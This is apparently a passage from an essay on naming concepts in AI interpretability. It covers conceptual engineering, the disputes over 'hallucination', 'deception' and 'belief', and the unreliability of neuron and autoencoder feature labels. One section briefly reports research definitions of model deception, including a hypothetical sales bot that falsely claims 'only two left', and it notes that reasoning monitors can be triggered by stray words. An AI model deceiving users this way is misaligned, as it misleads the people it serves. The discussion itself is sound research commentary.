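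If the models agreed with each other no more when using the new word than when using the description, the word would add nothing that they share. If they agreed much more, that would be evidence of a common concept that the description misses, and researchers would have a reason to look for what underlies it. Similarly, Mendel's peas became evidence about heredity in general only because the same ratios turned up in other species.

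## Designing a vocabulary on purpose

If several models turned out to share a concept that English has no word for, someone would have to decide what to call it. Philosophers call the study of such decisions conceptual engineering. *What is Conceptual Engineering and What Should It Be?* (Chalmers, 2020) defines it as designing concepts, implementing them by getting people to use them, and evaluating them. Chalmers credits the term to Richard Creath, who used it in 1990 for the work of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap.

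### Carnap's explication

Carnap used the word *explication* for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* lists four criteria for the new concept. It should be similar enough to the old one to be used in most of the same cases, and it should be exact, with clear rules for its use. It should also be fruitful, meaning that it helps people state general laws or link one theory to another. If several candidates do equally well on these three, the simplest is best.

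A redefined concept can be less similar to the everyday one if that makes it more fruitful. The everyday concept of a fish once included whales, but biologists excluded them because a category without whales was more useful in research.

Carnap's work on *confirmation* shows what exactness can achieve. Scientists say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis, and Carnap distinguished two things they might mean. With $H$ for the hypothesis, $E$ for the evidence and $t$ for some high threshold, they are

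$$P(H \mid E) > t \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(H \mid E) > P(H)$$

Saying that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis can mean that it makes the hypothesis probable, or that it makes the hypothesis more probable than before. A positive test for a rare disease might raise a patient's chance of having it from 0.1% to 2%, which confirms the diagnosis only in the second sense. Confusing the two senses had led to a paradox in which every statement confirmed every other. Carnap was trying to make the word precise, but he mixed up the two senses himself in parts of his book's first edition.

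### Changing the subject

Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing a concept doesn't solve the original problem, and is only a way "to change the subject". His objection applies to AI. Suppose someone asks whether a model understands contracts, and a researcher answers yes after defining *understanding* as scoring above 90% on a contract test. If the person wanted to know whether to rely on the model for an unusual contract, they still don't know.

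Carnap replied that many philosophical problems come from the vagueness of ordinary words, so nothing of value is lost when a clearer question replaces the old one. That is a good reply when the old question was confused, but the question about contracts wasn't. Chalmers has a simpler answer for people who coin a new word instead of redefining an old one. They can admit that they are changing the subject and argue that the new subject is interesting.

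Whether a change to a concept is an improvement depends on what the concept is for. Sally Haslanger made this question central to her work on gender and race, asking what we want these concepts to be as well as what they are. She proposed analysing *woman* in terms of oppression, to serve the aims of social justice. *Explication or Amelioration?*, written for *The Monist*, warns that conceptual engineers are splitting into those who want exactness and those who want justice, and argues that both should start from the needs a concept serves. People who name machine concepts also have different needs. An engineer who wants shorter answers needs a word that works in a prompt, while an auditor needs one that picks out the same cases every time.

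### Who controls a word

Herman Cappelen, whose 2018 book *Fixing Language* helped establish the field, doubts that anyone has much control over what words mean. His reason is semantic externalism, the view that a word's meaning depends partly on its history and on the community that uses it, as Kripke and Putnam argued for *gold*. If he is right, a researcher can't change what *belief* means by publishing a definition.

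Chalmers thinks changing how people use a word is enough for most purposes. If everyone applies *marriage* to same-sex couples, it matters little whether some historical link still ties the word to its old meaning. He sees getting people to change their usage as the harder problem, and says his own attempts have failed far more often than they have succeeded.

Adding a new word to a frozen model removes half of this difficulty, because the model has no community to defer to, but people still have to adopt the word in the usual way.

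### Four ways to name a machine concept

Chalmers distinguishes making a new concept from repairing an old one, and using an old word from using a new one. This leaves roughly four choices for a machine concept that has no name or a bad one.

The first option is to keep the ordinary word. Readers don't have to learn a new term, but they will assume that everything they know about the ordinary concept also applies to the machine concept.

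Another option is to mark an existing word. Hewitt and colleagues use a superscript, writing $\text{good}^m$ for a machine's concept and $\text{ensure}^h$ for a human one. Philosophers often put another word in front, as Ned Block did when he separated "access consciousness" from other things called consciousness. Readers can see that the marked word differs from the ordinary one, but not how it differs. Superscripts are also easily lost in speech.

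A researcher could instead redefine the ordinary word. This is attractive when the word already has a role that the new concept should take over. Chalmers points out that *civil union* never had the legal and social force of *marriage*, which is a reason to widen the meaning of *marriage*. But redefinition causes confusion, because people use the old and new meanings at the same time. He thinks a redefinition is unlikely to succeed unless its author is powerful, lucky or speaking to a small community. Interpretability researchers may be a small enough community, but their words soon reach journalists and lawmakers.

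The last choice is to coin a new word. This avoids false familiarity, but people have to learn and remember the word, and most will see no reason to. Tsvibt suggests first asking whether a word for the idea already exists and whether a short phrase would do. Building the word from familiar parts makes it easier to remember, but also brings back some of their old associations.

### Naming a "sentiment" unit

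OpenAI's "sentiment neuron" is a good test for these choices. Its network was trained on Amazon reviews, and Hewitt and colleagues report that the unit matched human labels reasonably well on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews. In reviews, being pleased and recommending something usually go together, so the unit might track the emotional tone of a text, or only whether the writer approves of the thing under review.

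Suppose a researcher finds a similar unit today and suspects that it tracks approval. Here are four candidate names, the last of which is made up for this example:

| Name | What a reader would infer |
|---|---|
| *Sentiment unit* | It tracks emotional tone in any text, so a company could use it to find distressed customers |
| *Sentiment*$^m$ *unit* | It tracks something like emotional tone, with unknown differences |
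| *Sentiment*, redefined as this unit's average activation | The same as for the ordinary word, unless the reader saw the definition |
| *Starlean* | Nothing at first, then that the text leans toward a high star rating |

On similarity, the ordinary word does well as long as people apply it to reviews, and badly on a letter of condolence, which is sad but doesn't rate anything. On exactness, the marked word is no better than the ordinary one until someone adds a rule. A simple rule would be that a text of $n$ tokens counts as positive when

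$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i > t$$

where $a_i$ is the unit's activation at token $i$ and $t$ is a threshold. The same rule could define any of the four names, so exactness doesn't decide between them. Nor does simplicity, because all four refer to one unit.

The remaining criterion is fruitfulness, which Chalmers ties to the claims a concept plays a part in. *Starlean* suggests testable claims, such as that raising the unit's activation will make the model recommend whatever it is describing. The word *sentiment* suggests different claims, such as that raising the activation will make a short story more cheerful.

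To settle the matter, the researcher needs texts in which mood and approval come apart, such as praise for a heartbreaking film or a gleeful attack on a bad restaurant. Suppose the unit's average activations on four sets of texts came out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Cheerful text | Sad text |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Doesn't recommend | −0.6 | −0.8 |

Averaged over mood, the difference between recommending and not recommending is $0.8 - (-0.7) = 1.5$. Averaged over approval, the difference between cheerful and sad is $0.15 - (-0.05) = 0.2$. With numbers like these, the name *sentiment* would mislead people in the cases where they most need to know what the unit does. If the two differences were swapped, *starlean* would be the bad name. If both were large, neither name would fit, and the researcher might do better to report the two numbers and leave the unit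 unnamed.

### "Hallucination"

Few researchers test names in this way before the names spread, and philosophers are now arguing about several that have already spread. The most disputed is *hallucination*. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) traces it back well before chatbots. In 1982 it described complete misreadings that a text-processing program produced without any sign of error. Image-processing researchers used it in 1985 and 1999 for invented detail that could be useful.

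They object that the word suggests perception and inner experience, which they say language models lack. They also object that a company can benefit from the everyday meaning of *agent* or *reasoning*, then retreat to a narrow technical definition when challenged. They call this *glosslighting*, a blend of *glossary* and *gaslight*, and argue that footnotes and scare quotes don't excuse it, because anyone could foresee how the public will understand the words. They would prefer researchers to use plain technical terms.

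Their own coinage, *glosslighting*, shows how hard it is to avoid loaded words. It echoes *gaslighting*, which suggests deliberate abuse, so they have to explain that people can glosslight without meaning to. A reader who meets the word elsewhere won't have that explanation.

Critics disagree about what should replace *hallucination*:

- Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* argues for *bullshit*, in the sense of talk that is indifferent to the truth. Chatbots would then be bullshitting even when they are right.
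- Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject *hallucinate*, *confabulate* and *bullshit* alike, even as metaphors, because they think the human mind is the wrong place to look for comparisons.
- Ariso Salgado and Bannister (2025), in *'AI lost the prompt!'*, want to replace *hallucination* using a distinction from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who separated ordinary mistakes from irregularities so odd that they don't count as mistakes at all. They note that researchers have already published hundreds of definitions and classifications.

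Some people would rather define *hallucination* than drop it. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) acknowledges the dispute over the word but keeps it, and applies it to any response that can't be fully verified against its source material.

That definition is more exact by Carnap's standard, but it also shows how much the choice of definition matters. Suppose a model summarises an article that gives the wrong year for a treaty. One summary repeats the wrong year. Another leaves out the year and correctly names a signatory the article never mentioned. Under this definition, only the second summary contains a hallucination. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) describes the usual meaning as factually incorrect output presented as true, and under that meaning only the first summary contains one. Two teams could therefore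 report different hallucination rates for the same summaries without either making an error.

This seems a bigger practical problem than the suggestion of inner experience. A person who hears that a chatbot hallucinated a citation probably concludes, correctly, that the citation doesn't exist. LaCroix and colleagues support their worry mainly with headlines, which don't show what readers believe. Researchers could easily find out by giving two groups the same report, worded with *hallucinated* for one and *made an unsupported claim* for the other, and asking what each group expects the system to do next. The word is so well established that *LLMs don't hallucinate* sounds false to most people, as LaCroix and colleagues point out, and a replacement would require the slow social work that Chalmers describes.

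### "Deception" and "belief"

Researchers disagree about whether *deception* requires intention. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts a psychological definition, on which a model deceives when it deliberately tries to create a belief it considers false. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) leaves intention out, as researchers on animal behaviour do, and looks for misrepresentations that can change what the recipient does, typically to the deceiver's benefit. A sales bot that had learned to write "only two left" under every product would be deceptive on the second definition, but on the first that would depend on whether it had any belief about the stock.

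*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* treats hallucination as separate from deception, whereas *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) includes it in a broad category of deception that need not involve goals. The broad category is useful for listing the ways a model can mislead people. It works poorly in headlines, because a made-up citation and a hidden plan would both count as deception, and readers would probably assume a hidden plan.

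The dispute over *belief* is about whether the ordinary word is already correct. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that sophisticated language models literally have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. Their view fits Cappelen's doubts about control, since it doesn't require anyone to change what *belief* means. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) is more cautious. It says researchers should be careful with their language, but argues that many strong objections to humanlike terms rest on misconceptions about minds and machines, such as the idea that a system trained to predict the next token can't develop anything as complex as cognition.

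*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that the text models produce has no literal meaning, though people can still gain true beliefs from it. Other researchers coin or qualify words to avoid such disputes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some use the term "instrumental knowledge" to distinguish a system's abilities from human knowledge. The added adjective didn't settle the argument, because other cognitive scientists have answered that language models don't know anything in the human sense at all.

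Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire". A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour makes sense on the interpretation that it has the belief, and the term leaves open whether the belief is real. If a model keeps writing code for Linux, an engineer can say that it quasi-believes it is on a Linux machine, and fix the code without settling that question. This is probably the best of the marked terms, because it has a definition and a clear use. People may take *quasi* to mean *fake*, though, and so think the term denies that the belief is real.

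### Keeping a word through retraining

All these words outlive any particular model, unlike a trained neologism. A new version of the same model may accept the old vector but respond to it differently. The superscript in $\text{good}^m$ also doesn't identify which machine the word belongs to.

Until 2019 the kilogram had a similar weakness, because it was defined as the mass of one metal cylinder kept near Paris. Metrologists then redefined it using a physical constant, so that any well-equipped laboratory can use the definition. A shared word for a machine concept would also need a public definition that doesn't depend on one vector. The definition could consist of the training examples, a description in ordinary language, and difficult test cases with agreed answers. When a company replaced its model, researchers would train a new embedding on the same examples and check it against the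 test cases.

They would have to use the original test cases every time. Suppose the cases are pairs of answers, the word picks one from each pair, and each version of the word agrees with the version before it on 95% of them. That sounds stable, but if the changes are independent, agreement with the original after ten versions is

$$\frac{1 + (2 \times 0.95 - 1)^{10}}{2} \approx 67\%$$

where 50% would be chance. No single update would look alarming, yet people who learned the word at the start would be wrong about a third of the pairs.

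A word like ~good, which stands for answers that Gemma itself would grade highly, is harder to maintain. The people maintaining it could publish a large set of answers with the original Gemma's grades and train later models to reproduce those grades. The word would then keep its meaning, but it would describe an increasingly outdated model. Or they could let ~good mean whatever the current model would grade highly. The word would then stay useful for predicting that model, but people would have to relearn it after every release.

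## When a name gives an illusion of understanding

Someone could keep ~good stable through ten releases of Gemma without finding out what it stands for. After a few years of use, the word would probably feel familiar, and people easily mistake familiarity for understanding. AI researchers ran into this problem long before language models, when they named the parts of their programs.

### McDermott's renaming test

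In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) ridiculed researchers who named pieces of code after what they hoped the code would do. He called these names wishful mnemonics and, according to a blog post by Paine (2009), admitted to making such mistakes himself. For example, a programmer might call a program's main loop UNDERSTAND even if it only looks up each word of a sentence in a table. Someone who reads in the code that the program receives a sentence and then runs UNDERSTAND may conclude that it understands. McDermott thought the programmer was the person most likely to be fooled.

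His remedy was to rename the loop G0034 and then try to convince someone that G0034 does some part of what we call understanding. The program runs the same way under either name, so if the case for understanding fails after the change, it depended on the reader's knowledge of English.

McDermott also applied the test to programs that stored facts as links between named items. One such link might state that happiness is a state of mind:

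$$\text{IS-A}(\text{HAPPINESS}, \text{STATE-OF-MIND}) \;\longrightarrow\; \text{IS-A}(\text{HAPPINESS}, \text{G1073})$$

Drew McDermott took the link (IS-A HAPPINESS STATE-OF-MIND), replaced STATE-OF-MIND with G1073, and thought the result looked "much more dubious". *Truly Part of You*, an essay on what it takes to really know something, goes further and replaces every name. The result is G1071(G1072, G1073), and nobody could tell whether it was about happiness or hamburgers.

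The word *gene* passes this test because the theory that uses it makes predictions. Its Ramsey sentence replaces the word with a variable and still implies that a quarter of the hybrids' offspring will have green peas. The happiness link implies nothing once its names are removed, because the program had no other information about happiness.

### Borrowed words

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, argues that wishful mnemonics are still everywhere in AI and now include the names of tests, such as the General Language Understanding Evaluation, a well-known set of language tasks. When programs beat the human scores on tests with names like this, news headlines said that computers were getting better than people at reading. Mitchell objects that the tests cover only a narrow version of each skill, and that programs can often pass them by exploiting statistical patterns in the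 questions. Models have become far better readers since 2021, but the evidence for that is their performance on many other tasks, not the name of the test.

Many of the field's words come from psychology and keep their old associations. To a psychologist, *attention* means giving priority to the signals that matter for what a person or animal is doing. In a language model, it is the calculation that brings in information from other positions in the text. The two have little in common, but someone who hears that a model "pays attention" may picture something like concentration.

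Borrowed words can become harmless. James Watt defined *horsepower* by measuring the work of draft horses, and the word no longer misleads anyone about engines. This is easier for *horsepower* than for *attention*, because everyone agrees on how to measure horsepower.

The label *artificial intelligence* may suggest too much. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that it groups unrelated technologies, such as chess programs, translation software and protein models, and so creates the illusion of one flexible system. The argument was stronger when each of those jobs needed its own program. A single language model can now translate, converse and play some chess, so the impression of one flexible system is partly correct.

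McDermott's test should also apply to unflattering names. Bender and her co-authors coined *stochastic parrot* in 2021 for systems that string words together according to probability. The name isn't evidence that a model can't reason, just as calling its main loop UNDERSTAND isn't evidence that it can.

### Patterns in random directions

The parts of a trained network start out with codes as names, as McDermott recommended. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a part most strongly and give it an English label.

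*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gave an early warning about this procedure. The team studied neuron 221 in BERT, a Google language model from 2018, and found the sentences that activated it most strongly in several collections of text. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Someone with only one of these collections would have confidently given the neuron a wrong label.

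The team then checked how easily people see such patterns. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and decided whether each set had something in common. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in the activations, or sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from but not whether they were top sentences or random ones.

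| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 20 of 25 | 2 | 3 |
| Random directions | 27 of 33 | 6 | 0 |
| Random sentences | 4 of 29 | 11 | 14 |

Random directions seemed as meaningful as neurons because BERT places similar sentences close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours, and neighbours tend to share a topic. Across the four collections, the team found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

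A coherent list of examples is weak evidence that a part of the network, or a new word, stands for anything. A researcher could coin a word for a random direction and illustrate it with ten convincing sentences.

### Labels that miss half of what a neuron does

In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write labels for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used each label to predict the neuron's activations on ten pieces of text, five of which were among those that activated the neuron most. The label's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The average score was only 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024).

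In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 neurons chosen at random from the roughly 1,700 whose labels had scored at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing words that fit each label, and the team checked whether the neuron responded. They also searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and checked whether the label covered them. On average, the neurons responded to 64% of the words that fit their labels, and the labels covered 50% of the words that activated the neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to *Wednesday* but not to *Thursday*.

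A label can be half wrong and still get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score will reveal the mistake only if one of the five randomly chosen texts contains "2001". If a fraction $n$ of texts do, the chance of that is

$$1 - (1 - n)^5 \approx 5n$$

With one text in a thousand, the mistake would go unnoticed 99.5% of the time. Huang and colleagues avoided this by starting from the label and generating words that fit it.

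They also tested whether the neurons played the role their labels implied. For a neuron labelled with years, for example, they could give the model a prompt like "The year after 2023 is", replace the neuron's activation with its value from a prompt about another year, and check whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons played such a role.

### Sparse autoencoders

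Sparse autoencoders seem to find cleaner units than single neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024) compared randomly chosen features from an autoencoder with randomly chosen neurons in one of Anthropic's Claude models, and found the features significantly easier to explain and more specific.

Labels for autoencoder features are still wrong often enough to matter. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined published autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, with labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini. Some labels were good. For example, a feature labelled "expressions of regret, mourning, and sadness" responded to grief, and turning it up made the model's text sadder. But a feature labelled "references to coffee" also responded to *coffin*, and a feature labelled with climate change was active on 96.67% of all tokens. Another,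 labelled as tracking drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", did not respond to the word *coffee* on its own but did respond to "cup of poison".

Ronge and colleagues also found five coffee features in a single layer. They wrote ten words or phrases to fit each label and measured which feature responded most strongly to each list. By their figures, the intended feature responded most strongly for two of the five lists, where one would be expected by chance. So the names suggested distinctions that the features mostly didn't make. They chose their examples to illustrate what can go wrong, so the examples don't show how common such failures are.

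Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, do give a rate, for features that researchers would label as *reasoning*. The usual way to find these features is to compare text that contains step-by-step reasoning with text that doesn't, and pick the features whose activations differ most. The team did this in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, taking the top 100 features each time. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each feature, such as *wait*, into text with no reasoning in it, and measured the change in standard deviations:

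$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{injected}} - \bar{a}_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is the feature's average activation with and without the inserted words, and $s_{\text{pooled}}$ is the combined standard deviation. Inserting these few words activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination. For each of the rest, a language model wrote text that activated the feature but contained no reasoning, and paraphrases of real reasoning that didn't activate it, so no feature passed every test.

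The tests are strict because the team classified each feature by its largest response to any of several ways of inserting words. A feature that really tracked reasoning might reasonably respond to *therefore*, and the team acknowledges that such words and reasoning usually occur together. Still, anyone who steered with these features, or used them to monitor a model, would want to know that a stray *wait* could activate them.

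They also suggest a reason why autoencoders might favour such words. An autoencoder is penalised for every direction it uses, so it tends to drop small contributions. Suppose a reasoning text adds 1 unit along a single direction for the word *wait*, and another unit for everything else about the reasoning, spread at random over 100 directions with about 0.1 in each. If the penalty removes 0.3 from every contribution, down to a minimum of zero, the *wait* direction keeps 0.7. By their formula, less than 0.3% of the squared size of the spread-out part survives. This is a simplified model, but it shows how an autoencoder can keep a word that accompanies reasoning and lose nearly everything else about the reasoning.

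Other recent studies add to the list of failures:

- Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, describe a feature that responds to the phrase "under someone's belt" but whose label was "belt". They also looked at labels for units in a Llama model, and found that the top tenth by predicted-activation score were barely better than average on two of their own tests. They did worse on purity, which measures whether strong activations occur only with the labelled concept.
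- *SAEExplainer* (2026) examined a feature whose published label was about web development. Text written to fit the label didn't activate it at all, because it responded to material about one programming language, Dart. Another feature had a label about third-person verbs but really responded to the word *Hates* in film titles.
- *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) cites a "refusal" feature that researchers identified in chat conversations and that failed to carry over to ordinary web text.
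- *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) looked for features that indicate whether a question is answerable. Few of the best features on one dataset did well on others.

A label can also be right about when a feature is active and wrong about what it does. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the example of a description that lists the apologetic words that activate a state, such as *sorry*, and adds that the state is where the model chooses to break bad news gently. A second model may be able to reconstruct the activation from the words alone. The description would then get the same score with or without the claim about breaking bad news gently, so a high score is no evidence for that claim. To test it, researchers would have to change the state and see whether the model delivered bad news more bluntly.

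### Whether coined words protect researchers

Hewitt and colleagues expect coined words to protect researchers from confirmation bias, but they tested their words only on models, not on researchers.

In Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid*, a candidate doctor explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which only restates the fact in grander words. Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017) tested whether such explanations satisfy people. They found that people were more satisfied by explanations of someone's behaviour that named a category than by explanations that described the same tendency without a name. Hemmatian and Sloman (2018) found that a label that added no information seemed to explain more when people believed a community had adopted it.

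If this carries over to AI, a coined word could become more misleading as more people adopt it, because adoption alone might make them feel that the word explains something. Hewitt and colleagues want communities to adopt their words. But neither experiment was about AI, and feeling satisfied by an explanation doesn't necessarily lead people to make worse predictions.

The best argument for coined words is that they have no everyday meaning to mislead readers. Readers told that a model has a *sentiment* unit will expect it to follow mood, but they would have to ask what ~c means. A new word can also reveal a mistake in an English label, as when a word trained on replies steered with an "evil" vector turned out to be mostly about dread.

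One argument against new words is that a noun suggests a single thing, which would be a mistake for neuron 221 whether its name was *song-meaning neuron* or something invented. Another is that the bias toward seeing patterns starts before anyone chooses a word. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' test, at least one annotator saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets of sentences, and calling such a pattern ~c would not have made it real.

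Researchers also still use English glosses. Every autoencoder feature has a neutral code, such as 18/9463, but they call that one the coffee feature because nobody can remember thousands of numbers. The same happens with neologisms. Hewitt and colleagues hid the label ~flattery from Gemma so that the English word couldn't reveal the meaning, but they could still see it themselves when they interpreted the results.

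An experiment could separate these effects. Interpretability researchers would each see ten texts that strongly activate a unit, then predict which of 20 new texts activate it and state how confident they are. A third would know the unit by a code, a third by an invented word, and a third by an automatically generated English label. Some units would be random directions. The main measure would be overconfidence, or average stated confidence minus the share of correct predictions.

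If people are more overconfident with the English label than with the invented word, borrowed meaning does harm and coining helps. If they are more overconfident with the invented word than with the code, having a name does harm of its own. Both could be true. If overconfidence varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, then detecting a difference of 5 points between two groups, with the usual 80% chance of success, would take about

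$$2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \left(\tfrac{15}{5}\right)^2 \approx 141$$

people per group. That is a lot of interpretability researchers, so the first version might have to use students with some training. A follow-up a month later could ask the people who had learned the invented word to explain it to a colleague. Their explanations would show how quickly it picks up an English meaning.

### Habits that don't depend on the answer

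Several precautions are worth taking even without that experiment. The easiest is to write new texts that fit the label and check whether they activate the neuron. For the average label in Huang and colleagues' sample, only 64% of such texts activate the neuron, so the chance that ten would all do so is $0.64^{10}$, or about 1%. Checking more of the texts that activate the neuron most strongly wouldn't expose a bad label, because the label was based on them.

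Researchers should also make predictions before they know what a unit is supposed to mean. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), the team hid the text that activated a feature and tried to work out its meaning only from its connections to other parts of the network. Seeing the text first can lead a researcher to look for connections that confirm a hunch. Researchers studying a trained word can similarly write down how they expect it to affect answers to awkward questions, such as one that needs a list, before asking the model for a definition.

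Researchers should also run the labeling method on random directions and on several kinds of text. If random directions get equally confident labels, that confidence is weak evidence that a label is correct. *SAGE* (2025) adds another safeguard by having a program propose several explanations for each feature and test them against the feature's activations.

Researchers can also make McDermott's test a routine check. A researcher keeps the codes in the working notes, collects the evidence for, say, five units, and gives a colleague the five sets of evidence and the five proposed names in shuffled order. Random matching would, on average, get one right per try and all five right once in 120 tries. If the colleague can't match them, the names came from the researcher's hopes or from evidence that isn't in the notes.

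It helps to publish a feature's code next to its name and, as *VASAE* (2026) recommends, to state what question the feature is meant to answer and what evidence supports that use. A name good enough for finding texts about places may not be good enough for predicting what the model will do with them.

Many of these units don't need a new word. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests that new terms are useful where existing concepts leave an important distinction unresolved. "The word *Hates* in film titles" is a clumsy description of one feature, but it is accurate and anyone can check it. A coined word would be shorter, but readers would have to look up the description to learn what it meant.
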